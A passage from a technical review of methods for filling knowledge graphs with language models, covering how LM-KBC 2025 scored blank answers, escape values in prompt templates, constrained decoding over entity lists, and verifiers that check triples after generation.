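For city of death, the baseline scored 0.08 for precision, 0.65 for recall and 0.08 for F1 on 100 people. The gap between recall and F1 comes from the way the competition scores blanks. A blank always gets full precision, even when a correct answer exists, as Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, in *Judge, Generator, Executioner*, point out. Any answer gets full recall if the person has no city to find. With the scores multiplied by 100, and at most one city named per person, this gives:

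cities named where none was on record = recall − F1

real cities left blank = precision − F1

The baseline model named a city of death for 65 − 8 = 57 people who had none on record, and it left a real city blank for 8 − 8 = 0 people. The entrants' scores together imply that 57 or 58 of the 100 people had no city of death on record, so the model named a city for all of them or all but one. It almost never used the escape value, although it had been given one with an example of its use.

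Some of the 57 cities may be correct, because the official answer can be blank when a person has died but the organisers don't know in which city. But most of these triples would be false, and many would record the deaths of living people.

The same arithmetic works for the five entries. The last row shows what a completely blank file would have scored.

| Method | F1 | City named where none was on record | Wrong city | Real city left blank | Correct city |
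|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.08 | 57 | 35 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.09 | 57 | 34 | 0 | 8 or 9 |
| Description before answer | 0.41 | 24 | 11 | 24 | 7 or 8 |
| Reasoning examples and voting | 0.56 | 8 | 7 | 29 | 6 or 7 |
| Trained prompt | 0.54 | 6 | 1 | 39 | 2 or 3 |
| Model judging its own answers | 0.52 | 6 | 3 | 39 | 0 or 1 |
| Blank file | 0.57 or 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 42 or 43 | 0 |

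No method found noticeably more correct cities than the baseline. The higher scores come from leaving fields blank, and a completely blank file would have scored higher than every method. Clay and colleagues tested an empty file on the competition's validation data, and it scored 0.203 across all six relations, against the baseline's 0.200. This scoring rewards blanks too much, which is the opposite fault to that of Hits@1, which gives no credit for a correct blank.

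Precision is misleading here too. The voting method had a precision of 0.85, but 15 of the 21 or 22 cities it named were wrong. It would still add far fewer wrong triples to a graph than the baseline, which would add 92 and get about as many right as the voting method.

### What the entrants tried

More detailed instructions did not help with city of death. In *Examining 4-bit quantized Qwen3-8B for object prediction @ LM-KBC 2025*, Sam wrote separate prompts for each relation, but the model still named 57 cities where none was on record. Another experiment gave the model its own answers to correct if necessary, but precision for this relation was still only 0.16 on the validation data.

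In *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer*, He and Razniewski reduced the number to 24. Their system asked the model to describe the person, then to extract the city from that description, answering "none" if it did not know or was uncertain. This escape value is broader than the baseline's, which covered only questions with no answer, so a model that does not know whether someone has died can use it without deciding.

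But the description prompt asked the model to focus on "where they died", which assumes the person is dead. He and Razniewski reviewed 25 wrong answers across five relations and traced 24 to the description step. A neutral question might have worked better in that step.

The winning entry, by Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq, used worked examples in which the first step is to consider whether the person has died. In one, about the German photographer Konrad Rufus Müller, the answer is "None" because there is no information suggesting he has died. The system then sampled 20 answers per question and kept a city only if it appeared often enough, which should remove many one-off guesses. The final scores do not separate the effect of the examples from that of the voting.

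A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote most of the examples. A program kept those that reached a correct or partly correct answer, which probably included some lucky guesses. In one published example, the reasoning places the death of the Dutch writer Jeroen Brouwers in Maastricht "or possibly in a different city", but the answer is "Maastricht". An example like that could teach a model to write a triple even when its reasoning is uncertain.

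Creo, Guéret and colleagues, in *Soft Thinking*, replaced the worded instructions with ten trained vectors per relation, which the model reads in place of written reasoning. They suggest that their high score on this relation reflects plausible guesses, such as an Irish city for someone with an Irish name. But 51 or 52 of the system's 54 correct results were blanks, and only two or three were cities. The vectors may mostly have taught the model that "None" is a common answer to this question.

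Clay and colleagues had the model generate at least 15 candidates per question and then score them in several rounds, which were so strict that almost every candidate failed. Only their entry has a published score for empty cases across all relations. It left 90% of the truly empty cases blank, but only 25% of its blanks were correct, for an F1 of 0.39. Some of these blanks may have been answers that the scoring program could not read.

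A simpler version of the filter did better in *Noise or Nuance*, another paper by Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha. Judging each candidate raised precision from 0.101 to 0.438 on 100 questions, while recall barely changed (0.310 to 0.305). Part of the gain again comes from scoring every blank as fully precise.

Some fields in the competition had no value the model could give when it didn't know the answer. He and Razniewski asked for the area of Hopen, an island in Svalbard, and the model reasoned its way to 1,600 square kilometres, when the true figure is 47. Their template for areas required "one number only" and did not include the instruction to answer "none" when uncertain, yet they present the error as a failure to follow that instruction.

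The same system asked for the winners of the Max Planck Medal, a German physics prize, decade by decade. None of the people it named for the 1990s onwards had ever won the medal. They were real physicists, so a check for invented entities would have passed them all.

All of these results come from one model with eight billion parameters. According to LM-KBC, the same three relations could be empty in the 2024 edition. The best entry on the LM-KBC (2024) leaderboard scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.44 for the 2025 winner. Most entrants in 2024 gave their models outside knowledge, which probably explains much of the difference, although the 2025 edition also had harder numeric relations. AKBC (2026), the workshop that runs the latest edition, allows models with up to 32 billion parameters and defines empty answers more precisely. Under its rules, for example, a subsidiary without its own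 listing has no stock exchange.

### Rules for templates

The evidence supports a few rules for anyone who fills a graph from templates, though some have firmer support than others.

- Put an escape value in every field, especially those with a fixed list of choices, and do not set a minimum number of items. GPT-5.5's change from 100% to 0% is the best evidence for this.
- Define the escape value to cover both facts that do not exist and facts that the model cannot find. Separate values for the two would help editors decide which gaps to research, but none of these studies tested that.
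- Have the program turn an escape value into no triple, and search free-text fields for disclaimers. Otherwise the graph may acquire entities called "None" or "no quote available".
- Ask whether a fact can exist before asking what it is: first whether the person has died, then where. The competition's winner did this, although nobody has measured its effect alone.
- Include worked examples in which the reasoning ends in a blank. The baseline's bare "None" was not enough for Qwen3-8B.
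- Record a refusal as a blank and do not retry until the model returns a complete form.
- Before a large run, test the chosen model on fields known to be empty and on fields with known answers. Count both the empty fields it fills and the real answers it leaves blank, because a model that always answers "None" makes no errors of the first kind.

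## Does limiting answers to a fixed list of entities stop invention?

If a program enforces the list, the model can only name entities on it, so it can't add a non-existent entity to the graph unless the list already contains one. It can still choose the wrong entity, and it must if the right one is missing and it can't leave a blank. In one completion system from 2026, the list contained a correct answer for 80% of queries, but the system ranked a correct answer first for only 37%. A fixed list also keeps out new entities, and finding them is often the reason for using a model.

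### Three ways to impose a list

The simplest way to limit answers to a fixed list is to put the permitted names in the prompt. *Learning Chain of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and Even Literals* (Baci, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to find good completion prompts, and one of them includes an instruction to name entities "found among the provided entities". Such an instruction doesn't prevent the model from writing other names.

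Long lists also take up a lot of space in the prompt. Wikipedia has about 6 million article titles, and *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) reports that they average six tokens each. A prompt listing them all would need about 36 million tokens. At the same rate, the 14,541 entities in the test set FB15k-237 would add about 87,000 tokens to every query. Baci and colleagues used small graphs and cite the token limit as an obstacle to using larger ones.

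The model can also answer with an identifier, such as Wikidata's Q2887 for Santiago in Chile. This separates entities that share a name, but models handle bare numbers badly, and a single wrong digit may point to another entry. De Cao and colleagues trained one version of their system to write entity names and another to write numbers. On 3,396 mentions of entities in text, the scores were 88.8 with names and 68.5 with numbers. The gap narrowed (59.9 against 55.0) when the wording in the text shared nothing with the entity's name, so much of the advantage comes from overlapping words. A prompt can avoid the problem with identifiers by numbering a list of names and asking for the number.

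The strictest way is constrained decoding, which enforces the list during generation.

### Decoding over a tree of three names

Using this method to name entities goes back to GENRE, a system that De Cao and colleagues built to match names in a text to Wikipedia articles by writing out the article's title. GENRE stores the permitted titles in a prefix tree, where titles that begin alike share a path until they diverge. At each step, it looks up which words can come next and rules out the others. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2023) describes the same step in a later system as setting the probability of invalid tokens to 0.

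Suppose a model must complete (Tim Burton, educatedAt, ?) from a list of three names: "Burbank High School", "California Institute of Technology" and "Harvard University". Burton also attended the California Institute of the Arts, but the list leaves it out. The table shows what happens if the program keeps only the most likely permitted word at each step. The probabilities are made up, and the example uses whole words instead of tokens.

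| Written so far | Permitted next words | Model's probabilities | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Burbank, California, Harvard | California 0.70, Burbank 0.20, Harvard 0.01 | California |
| California | Institute | Institute 0.95 | Institute |
| California Institute | of | of 0.99 | of |
| California Institute of | Technology | the 0.97, Technology 0.02 | Technology |

The model was about to write a true answer, but the program blocked "the" at the last step. The only name the model could still complete was a university that Burton never attended.

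GENRE reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial names (around ten) instead of one. It then compares the finished names by multiplying the model's original probabilities:

score(name) = p(first word) × p(second word, given the first) × …

"California Institute of Technology" scores 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.013. If the model gives "High" a probability of 0.90 after "Burbank", and then "School" 0.98, "Burbank High School" scores higher, at 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.18. If the program instead rescaled the probabilities of the permitted words at each step to add up to 1, "Technology" would have a probability of 1, and the California name would score 0.77 to Burbank's 0.22. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions and found that leaving the probabilities unscaled worked better.

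Beam search can still lose the right name. *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (2024), which studies beam search in document retrieval, points out that the search can't recover a name once it has dropped the beginning. In the table, beam search dropped "Burbank" at the first step. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that beam search can get the top answer right and still miss many other correct ones. This would matter for relations with many objects, such as the films an actor has appeared in.

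A later form of the method stores whole paths through a graph instead of single names. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, use it to answer questions from an existing graph. For "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", their program collects every path of up to two links from Ferguson, and the model can write only those paths. The model reached the correct answer, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, through Ferguson's son Thomas, whereas without this restriction it wrote a false path through a child to the wrong woman.

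### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished name is on the list, but not that the entity is the right one, that the triple is true or that a source supports it. Its usefulness also depends on the quality of the list. A list built from the first GPTKB, for example, would permit the invented entity Agent 71.

Suppose the list lacks the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model has to give one name for each question. At most 80 answers can be right, so precision can't exceed 80%, however good the model is. For questions with one answer each:

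precision = share of questions whose answer is on the list × share of those that the model gets right

A "none of these" option raises the ceiling to 100% if the model uses it for exactly those 20 questions, although the model still finds only 80 of the 100 answers. But models often fail to use such options. In the multiple-choice test from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time when it was right. At that rate, the model would decline about 2 of the 20 questions, and the ceiling would rise to only 80 ÷ 98, or about 82%.

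The most direct test of a list comes from GENRE, which De Cao and colleagues ran with and without one. Restricting the output raised its average F1 over six test sets. The score was 79.6 when GENRE wrote titles freely, 85.1 when the tree permitted every Wikipedia title, and 88.8 when the tree contained only a short list of candidates for each mention. The study doesn't report how many of the errors without a list were invented titles and how many were other spellings of the right one. With the list, every remaining wrong name is a real Wikipedia title. The score covers only mentions that have a Wikipedia entry, so it excludes cases like the 20 unanswerable questions.

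Luo and colleagues report "zero hallucination", meaning that every path exists in the graph, but they calculated this 100% figure only for questions that the system answered correctly. On Complex WebQuestions, the harder of their two main test sets, the best version gave at least one correct answer to 75.8% of questions. Without the tree, the success rate barely changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. For example, the unrestricted model correctly said that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, after writing a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa.

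The restriction also ends once the path is complete. The model then writes its proposed answer freely, and a second, unrestricted model reads several paths and gives the final answer.

Valid paths are of little use if they are irrelevant. ChatGPT alone answered 59% of the questions in WebQSP, the easier test set, but only 28% when it used paths written by Llama 3.1 8B, which had the tree but no training for the task. After Luo and colleagues trained Llama to choose useful paths, ChatGPT answered 93%. Llama used the tree both times, so the improvement came from better choices among permitted paths.

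### Choosing from twenty candidates

Completion systems usually shorten the list before the language model sees it. *Finetuning Generative Large Language Models with Discrimination Instructions for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, DIFT, in which an older completion model ranks the graph's entities and passes on the top 20. The prompt contains these names in order, the incomplete triple, a description of the known entity and some of its other triples. LLaMA 2 7B picks one name, and the program moves it to the top of the ranking.

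The table shows how often the correct answer came first (Hits@1). Each cell gives the result for the older model alone, then with LLaMA before training, then with LLaMA after training (DIFT).

| Model that draws up the list | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 21.2% → 8.0% → 32.2% | 1.6% → 3.7% → 46.2% |
| SimKGC | 25.2% → 7.4% → 33.8% | 59.5% → 6.5% → 61.6% |
| CoLE | 29.4% → 3.3% → 36.4% | 53.8% → 11.7% → 56.9% |

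A list in the prompt is not enough, because the untrained model usually made the ranking worse. Even after training, results depend heavily on which model supplies the list. On WN18RR, DIFT scored 46.2% with TransE's candidates and 61.6% with SimKGC's. SimKGC alone scored 59.5%, higher than DIFT with either of the other two lists.

DIFT also relies on the order of the candidate names. When Liu and colleagues shuffled CoLE's candidates after training, Hits@1 on FB15k-237 fell from 36.4% to 16.8%, so the model had partly learned to favour names near the top. Also shuffling the lists during training raised Hits@1 to 32.4%, slightly above CoLE alone. On WN18RR, training and testing on shuffled lists gave 49.3%, below the 59.5% that SimKGC achieved without a language model.

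A longer list is more likely to contain the answer, but it also gives the model more wrong names to choose from. DIFT did best with about 30 candidates on FB15k-237 and 20 on WN18RR.

We can learn almost nothing about invention from these scores. DIFT uses a prompt and training, not constrained decoding, so LLaMA can still write a name outside the list. Liu and colleagues say that the model always predicts an entity in the graph, but they don't report a count of outputs that broke this rule. Their examples show why counting invented names would miss most errors. When asked for a filming location of *Mulholland Drive*, the three older models answered Paris, Berkeley and New York City, which are all real places, but the expected answer was Los Angeles.

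Later systems work in basically the same way. *Filter-then-Generate* (2024) uses RotatE, another older model, to list the candidates. *OMNIA* (2026) generates candidate triples from the graph, removes unlikely ones with TransE and uses a language model to judge the rest.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information*, report how often the list contains an answer, which makes it possible to separate two kinds of failure. Their system, CoSC, gets 20 candidates from a model called AdaProp. At least one correct entity was among them for 79.7% of queries on FB15k-237, and CoSC ranked a correct entity first for 36.7%. Out of 100 queries, that means:

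- about 37 had a correct entity in first place;
- about 20 had no correct entity on the list;
- about 43 had a correct entity on the list but another one in first place.

So CoSC lost about twice as many queries by ranking the candidates badly as by lacking the answer. Some of the 43 top choices may be correct even though the graph lacks those facts. DIFT, for instance, lost a point for correctly naming *The Last King of Scotland* as an English-language film.

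CoSC's scores are hard to compare with DIFT's. FB15k-237 has 20,466 test triples, but Wang and colleagues used 22,850 queries and allowed a query to have several correct answers. Having several correct answers probably makes a hit easier than in the usual test, which hides one answer at a time. CoSC's language model outputs a code for each entity it chooses, and the program ignores codes that match no candidate. An invented code therefore can't reach the graph, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model outputs one.

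### Closed vocabularies for building a graph

When a model builds a graph from text, a common compromise is to fix the list of types and relations but leave entities open. *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,464 relations from Wikidata. In one example, a sentence says that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. The model first writes (Nolan, directed, Inception) freely and labels the two entities as a human and a film. A program finds the ten closest Wikidata types for each entity, and the model picks one. The program then lists the relations that Wikidata allows between those types, in either direction, and the model picks the one that best fits the text.

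The next table shows the results of removing steps. "Matching" is the step that merges different names for one entity. The first two columns come from graphs built with GPT-4o-mini for 80 questions. The last column comes from a separate test in which GPT-4.1-mini had to answer questions from the graph alone.

| Version | Triples that fit the ontology | Graphs that contain the answer | F1 on questions |
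|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.5% | 96.2% | 55.9 |
| Without the ontology step | 15.2% | 97.5% | 48.8 |
| Without the ontology step or matching | 12.4% | 96.2% | 36.9 |

The rise from 15.2% to 96.5% follows almost directly from making the model choose permitted relations. The difference in the middle column is one question in 80. The gain in F1 is more meaningful because it shows that the graph became more useful. However, consistent names make facts easier to find, so the gain doesn't show that fewer triples were unsupported. Chepurova and colleagues did not count unsupported triples.

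About 3.5% of the triples still broke Wikidata's rules. Deleting them removed the answers to two of the 80 questions, so the system flags them instead of deleting them.

*GrOIL* (Mridul, Talukder and Seneviratne, 2026) uses closed lists to build the ontology itself from life insurance contracts. For a relation such as "hasAviationExclusion", the model has to pick the domain and range from classes that an earlier stage produced. It also picks each class's parent from a closed list. The paper describes this as a pipeline "without any unconstrained generation step", which is too strong, because the model helps to write the lists before they are closed. It names the classes when it labels groups of similar terms. Another step asks it for general classes that the documents never mention, such as "Exclusion" to cover "SuicideExclusion" and "WarExclusion".

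On two sample contracts, GrOIL's ontologies covered 85% and 77% of the test questions, compared with 63% and 40% for ontologies that a model wrote directly. But GrOIL also converts the documents into a graph and merges similar terms before it applies the lists. Mridul and colleagues did not test a version without the closed lists or count invented terms, so it is unknown how much the restriction contributed.

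### Letting new entities in

A closed list of entities still allows new facts between entities already on it. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) explicitly assumes that facts may be missing from the graph but every candidate entity is already there. This assumption suits graph completion, but not a graph meant to cover new companies or obscure people. A list taken from Wikidata would have excluded 36.8% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0, and most of those excluded are probably real.

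In *GenSPARQL* (2026), three models wrote names freely in answer to queries over two small graphs, one about the football World Cup and one about the Nobel Prize. Between 20% and 61% of each model's names referred to no entity in the graph. A closed list would have blocked all of these, but some may have been real entities that the graph lacked, such as national teams missing from the World Cup graph.

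An editor can add new entities to the list by hand. GENRE needs only the new title in its tree, with no description or retraining. De Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 Wikipedia articles created after the system's training data. GENRE identified all 19 entities whose exact title appeared in the text, and 14 of the other 31. This works well when the editor already knows which entities are new, but it doesn't help a model discover them.

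Other systems let the model write a name first and then look for a match, as GPTKB 2.0 does. Wikontic retrieves the ten existing entities with the most similar names and a compatible type, and the model checks whether any is the same thing. If one is, the program uses that entry and stores the new name as an alias. Otherwise it creates a new entry. In *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), the model writes a missing triple, such as (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time), then picks the most relevant of several similar entities in the graph.

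The rule for names without a good match determines which error the system makes. If the system always picks the closest existing entity, it will merge a new company into an older one with a similar name. If it creates an entry whenever nothing matches, it will add invented names as easily as real ones. Officer K.I.T.T. XVII, for example, would match nothing in the graph and be added as a new entity. In extraction, a program can at least require the name to appear in the source text. A model writing from memory has no source text, so deciding whether to add a new name takes evidence from outside the model.

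## How does checking after generation compare with restricting the prompt?

Checking after generation is better suited to removing unsupported facts, because a verifier can compare each triple with evidence, while a list of permitted relations in the prompt contains no evidence about the subject. But verifiers also discard true facts. In the clearest test, a verifier removed 55% of the wrong triples and 23% of the correct ones. The closest comparison, between putting an ontology in the prompt and correcting the output afterward, measured whether triples followed the ontology, not whether they were true.

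### One false triple and three checks

A verifier is a rule or second model that checks a triple before it enters the graph. It can compare the triple with the ontology, the source text, or outside evidence such as web pages. For example, it could check the triple (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Munich) against the text a model extracted it from, which says that Einstein was born in Ulm and grew up in Munich.

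The ontology check accepts this triple because Einstein is a person and Munich is a place. A check against the source should reject it, although a program that only searches for the names will find both and accept it. A check against outside evidence should also reject it, even if the source gives the wrong birthplace. The table shows what each check does with this triple and some others when it works as intended.

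| Triple | Ontology | Source text | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, 1879) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Munich) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same triple, if the text wrongly says he was born in Munich | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| (Albert Einstein, spouse, Mileva Marić), if the text does not mention her | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
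| (Albert Einstein, spouse, an invented woman) | Accepts | Rejects | Finds no support |

For extraction, outside evidence can't replace the source text, because it lets in true facts that the document does not state.

### A second model that reads the page

Apple combines a restricted prompt with later checks. Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025), in *ODKE+*, describe a system that has updated a working knowledge graph since May 2025, mainly from Wikipedia:

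1. For each type of entity, a program picks the relations that the graph uses most and that matter most for that type. It puts them in the prompt with short descriptions and any required units. This is the *ontology snippet*.
2. A model extracts facts that the page states explicitly, using only those relations. Separate hand-written rules extract facts from infoboxes.
3. A second model, the *Grounder*, reads the page text and one triple, and decides whether the text supports it. The program discards the triple if the answer is no.
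4. The *Corroborator* merges equivalent values and ranks competing ones, partly by how often each value appears across the sources.

The published example uses a page about a physician called Felton Ross, and the snippet lists eight relations, including "child" and "height". The text in the prompt omits his height and gives the number of his children, five, but not their names. The model can leave both relations out because the format requires only those that the text supports.

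The share of correct facts rose from 91% in the extraction model's raw output to 98.8% in the final output. Khorshidi and colleagues credit this rise to the Corroborator and separately report that the Grounder cut hallucinated extractions by 35%. If all the wrong facts were hallucinations and the Grounder discarded nothing correct, a 35% cut would raise the share of correct facts only to about 94%. The Grounder therefore probably does not explain most of the improvement.

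The paper does not report how many correct facts the checks discarded. It also does not report how the extraction model performed without the ontology snippet, so it is unclear how much the restricted prompt contributed to the initial 91%. Even at 98.8%, about 228,000 of the system's 19 million facts would be wrong.

### Four wrong triples removed for every three correct ones

*PERSEUS* (Dalal and McGinty, 2026) reports what its verifier discards. Llama 3 8B extracts triples without an ontology, and a program retrieves the three source sentences most relevant to each triple. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then scores the triple against each sentence. If the score is 0.7 or lower, the model scores the triple again with an earlier retrieved sentence added for context.

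| | Direct extraction | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Recall | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Correct triples | 2,232 | 1,722 |
| Wrong triples | 1,229 | 558 |

The paper's headline 11% gain in precision is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. Wrong triples fell by 671 (54.6%), but correct ones also fell, by 510 (22.8%). The scores come from CaRB, a benchmark that compares the output with triples extracted by human annotators, so some "wrong" triples may be supported facts that the annotators left out.

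The significance test that Dalal and McGinty cite to confirm the precision gain compares how many reference triples each version found, so it confirms the loss of recall instead. The precision gain is still too large to be plausibly due to chance. The same test data include 151 reference triples found only by the version with verification. A filter can't add triples, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in the extraction or the scoring.

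A shortcut also weakens the verifier. If a retrieved sentence contains both the subject and the object, the triple gets a confidence of 0.95, and the program keeps the higher of this score and the model's. The model can therefore accept a triple that fails the name search but can't reject one that passes. The sentence about Ulm and Munich contains both "Einstein" and "Munich", so the verifier would accept the false birthplace. Dalal and McGinty acknowledge that the shortcut accepts unrelated pairs and plan to replace it. The rules in Tiwari and colleagues' validator have a similar weakness.

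A system can recheck doubtful triples instead of discarding them. *LEC-KG* (2026) describes a system for texts about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals that sends triples of medium confidence back to a model along with evidence from the text. It reached 34.8% precision and 39.0% recall, compared with 24.2% and 27.1% for a prompt containing a few examples. The paper attributes the gain in recall to the recheck, but the system differs from the baseline in several other ways. About two thirds of its triples were still wrong by the benchmark's scoring.

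### Repairing triples that break the ontology

*Better Later Than Sooner* (Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio, 2026) leaves the ontology out of the extraction prompt. In its method, OAK+MEND, a model first writes triples freely. A program then maps their types and relations to the most similar ones in Wikidata, using a model to choose only when several are close. Fixed rules then find triples that violate a relation's domain or range. For each one, a model reads the source text and can swap the subject and object, replace the relation, add a type to either entity, or leave the triple unchanged.

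They also tested putting the relevant relations and their type rules in the extraction prompt instead. Both approaches used the same models and paragraphs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The token counts weight prompt tokens a quarter as much as generated ones because they are cheaper.

| Model | Method | Triples | Consistent with ontology | Tokens (millions) | F1 on questions |
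|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ontology in prompt | 67,197 | 97.9% | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mapping, no repair | 113,843 | 67.9% | 36.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mapping and repair | 112,737 | 98.4% | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ontology in prompt | 173,942 | 79.4% | 35.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mapping, no repair | 127,763 | 63.4% | 16.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mapping and repair | 127,108 | 96.8% | 26.8 | 56.4 |

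For GPT-OSS, repair after generation and the restricted prompt were almost equally consistent. However, the model wrote 40% fewer triples when the ontology was in the prompt, and fewer questions could be answered from the resulting graph. Some of the missing triples may have been unsupported, but the drop in answers suggests that many were useful. Repair kept nearly all the triples but had a higher total cost. For Qwen, repair was cheaper and far more consistent than the restricted prompt.

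The restricted prompt also led Qwen to add facts that the text did not state. One paragraph describes *The Magic Christmas Tree* as an American film. Qwen recorded the United States as its country of origin, which is reasonable, and also as its "location of creation", the place where people physically made it. A long list of similar relations may lead a model to use several for one fact. Repair would not remove the extra triple, because a country is an acceptable location.

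A triple can be consistent and still be false. For example, the method never examines (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Munich), because that triple breaks no type rules. The rise in consistency from 67.9% to 98.4% means that far fewer triples break those rules, but the figures would be the same if every repaired triple were false. Loconte and colleagues did not check the triples against the text. Their question scores give some reassurance, although they fell slightly after repair for both models on both sets of questions.

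A repair can also hide an error that the rules had detected. For example, if the rules flag a birth date for the city of Dublin, a model could repair the triple by adding the type "person" to Dublin. The triple would then be consistent, and because the program applies new types to all of an entity's triples, the rules would also accept a spouse for Dublin. The prompt requires added types to be plausible given the text, but it relies on the model to judge plausibility.

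The program swaps subject and object automatically whenever this satisfies the rules. This correctly changes (George Orwell, author, Animal Farm) to (Animal Farm, author, George Orwell). But Orwell also reviewed *Mein Kampf*, and if the mapping step mislabeled "reviewed" as "author", the swap would produce (Mein Kampf, author, George Orwell), which satisfies the rules but is false. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which the program drops malformed records instead of trying to correct them. Dropping records can't create new errors, but it loses any true fact that the model expressed badly.

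Orzechowski and colleagues studied database queries instead of triples, and measured the harm from acting on a faulty check. UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9% of wrong answers and 16.8% of correct ones, so its flags were hardly better than random. When models retried the flagged answers, they fixed 28.3% of the wrong ones and spoiled 1.0% of the correct ones. With one of the model-written ontologies, they fixed 11.4% and spoiled 24.2%.

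The same experiments suggest that restricting the prompt and checking afterwards address some of the same errors. Checking answers against the published ontology caught fewer wrong ones, by 14.3 percentage points, when the prompt had also contained that ontology than when it had contained one derived from the data. Presumably the model had already avoided some of the errors this check can detect. A check should therefore catch more of the remaining errors if it uses information that was not in the prompt.

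### Outside evidence and rare errors

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) tested whether models can use web pages to judge whether triples are true. The false triples in FactBench, one of their test sets, respect domain and range, so an ontology check would accept them. Web evidence raised Gemma 2 9B's F1 for identifying false triples from 0.74 to 0.89, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.72 to 0.90. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

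Nearly half of the triples in FactBench are false, unlike in most real graphs. In a sample from the graph YAGO, about 1% of the triples were false, and no model scored above 0.03 on them, with or without web evidence. Gemma 2's scores with web evidence imply that it caught about 3 of roughly 14 false triples and rejected around 190 true ones. If 1% of a graph is false, even a much better verifier that wrongly rejected only 2% of the true triples would remove about two true triples for every false one in the graph.

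Filtering can be worthwhile when precision matters more than coverage. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a filter that selects DBpedia facts for written texts. The filter reached precision of up to 0.98 with recall of around 0.75, so it lost about a quarter of the good facts. That loss is acceptable for a short article about a city, but not if the filter deletes the discarded facts from the graph.

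Checking triples against web evidence is also slow. Shami and colleagues report that judging a triple with documents usually took about two seconds, up to ten times as long as without them. Collecting the documents beforehand took about another six minutes per triple.

### Proposing missing facts and judging them

*OMNIA* starts from an existing graph and uses a verifier to add facts. It groups entities that share a relation and an object, then proposes that the facts about each one also hold for the others. In a graph about COVID-19, remdesivir and chloroquine both inhibit the virus, and remdesivir treats it, so the program proposes that chloroquine also treats it.

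The paper counts this as a correct missing fact because a source sentence reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved chloroquine for emergency use. The FDA withdrew that approval in June 2020 after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The source therefore supports the triple, but the claim turned out to be wrong, and checking the graph's structure could not reveal the error.

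To test the method, the researchers hid a fifth of each graph's triples. They then counted how many of the hidden triples appeared among the candidates and how many remained after the TransE filter.

| Graph | Hidden triples | Among the candidates | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 11,997 | 8,476 (71%) | 5,024 (42%) |
| FB15k-237 | 11,854 | 5,818 (49%) | 3,836 (32%) |
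| Socio-economic graph written by a model | 12,347 | 1,186 (10%) | 607 (5%) |

The final judge, Mistral 7B, receives similar triples from the same graph as evidence. Its best F1 was 0.91 on CoDEx-M, but only 0.68 on the socio-economic graph, which a language model had written. The test samples were half true and half false, so on that graph the judge did barely better than accepting every triple, which would score 0.67.

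A judge with the reported score of 0.91 could also still add many false triples. About 2.6 million CoDEx-M candidates remained after the filter, and only 5,024 of them, or about one in 520, were hidden triples. A judge that accepted 91% of true candidates and 9% of false ones would match the published score. If it judged all the candidates, it would add about 4,600 hidden triples and 235,000 others. Some of the others might be true facts that Wikidata lacks, but most would probably be false. At the reported speed, judging all 2.6 million candidates would take one machine about six months.

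The verdict can also depend on whether the verifier reads a claim as a triple or as a sentence. Mistral correctly rejected a triple that placed the pistachio genus in Theophrastaceae, an unrelated plant family, but accepted the same claim as an English sentence. When the researchers used a simple prompt to turn triples into sentences, the model changed the meaning of 8% of them, sometimes making a false triple look valid. A verifier that reads such a sentence judges a different claim from the one that would enter the graph. Explicitly telling the model not to correct anything eliminated these changes in a sample of 500.

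### Errors removed, facts lost and cost

| Method | Evidence | Errors removed | True facts lost | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODKE+ | Source page, agreement between sources | Wrong facts fell from 9% to 1.2% | Not reported | One model call per triple, plus ranking |
| PERSEUS | Source text | 55% of wrong triples | 23% of correct triples | A search and up to five tests per triple |
| OAK+MEND, GPT-OSS | Ontology | 95% of rule violations | Not measured | 88% more tokens than without repair |
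| *OMNIA*, filter on CoDEx-M | Rest of the graph | 71% of candidates, mostly false | 41% of hidden triples among the candidates | Under a minute for smaller samples |
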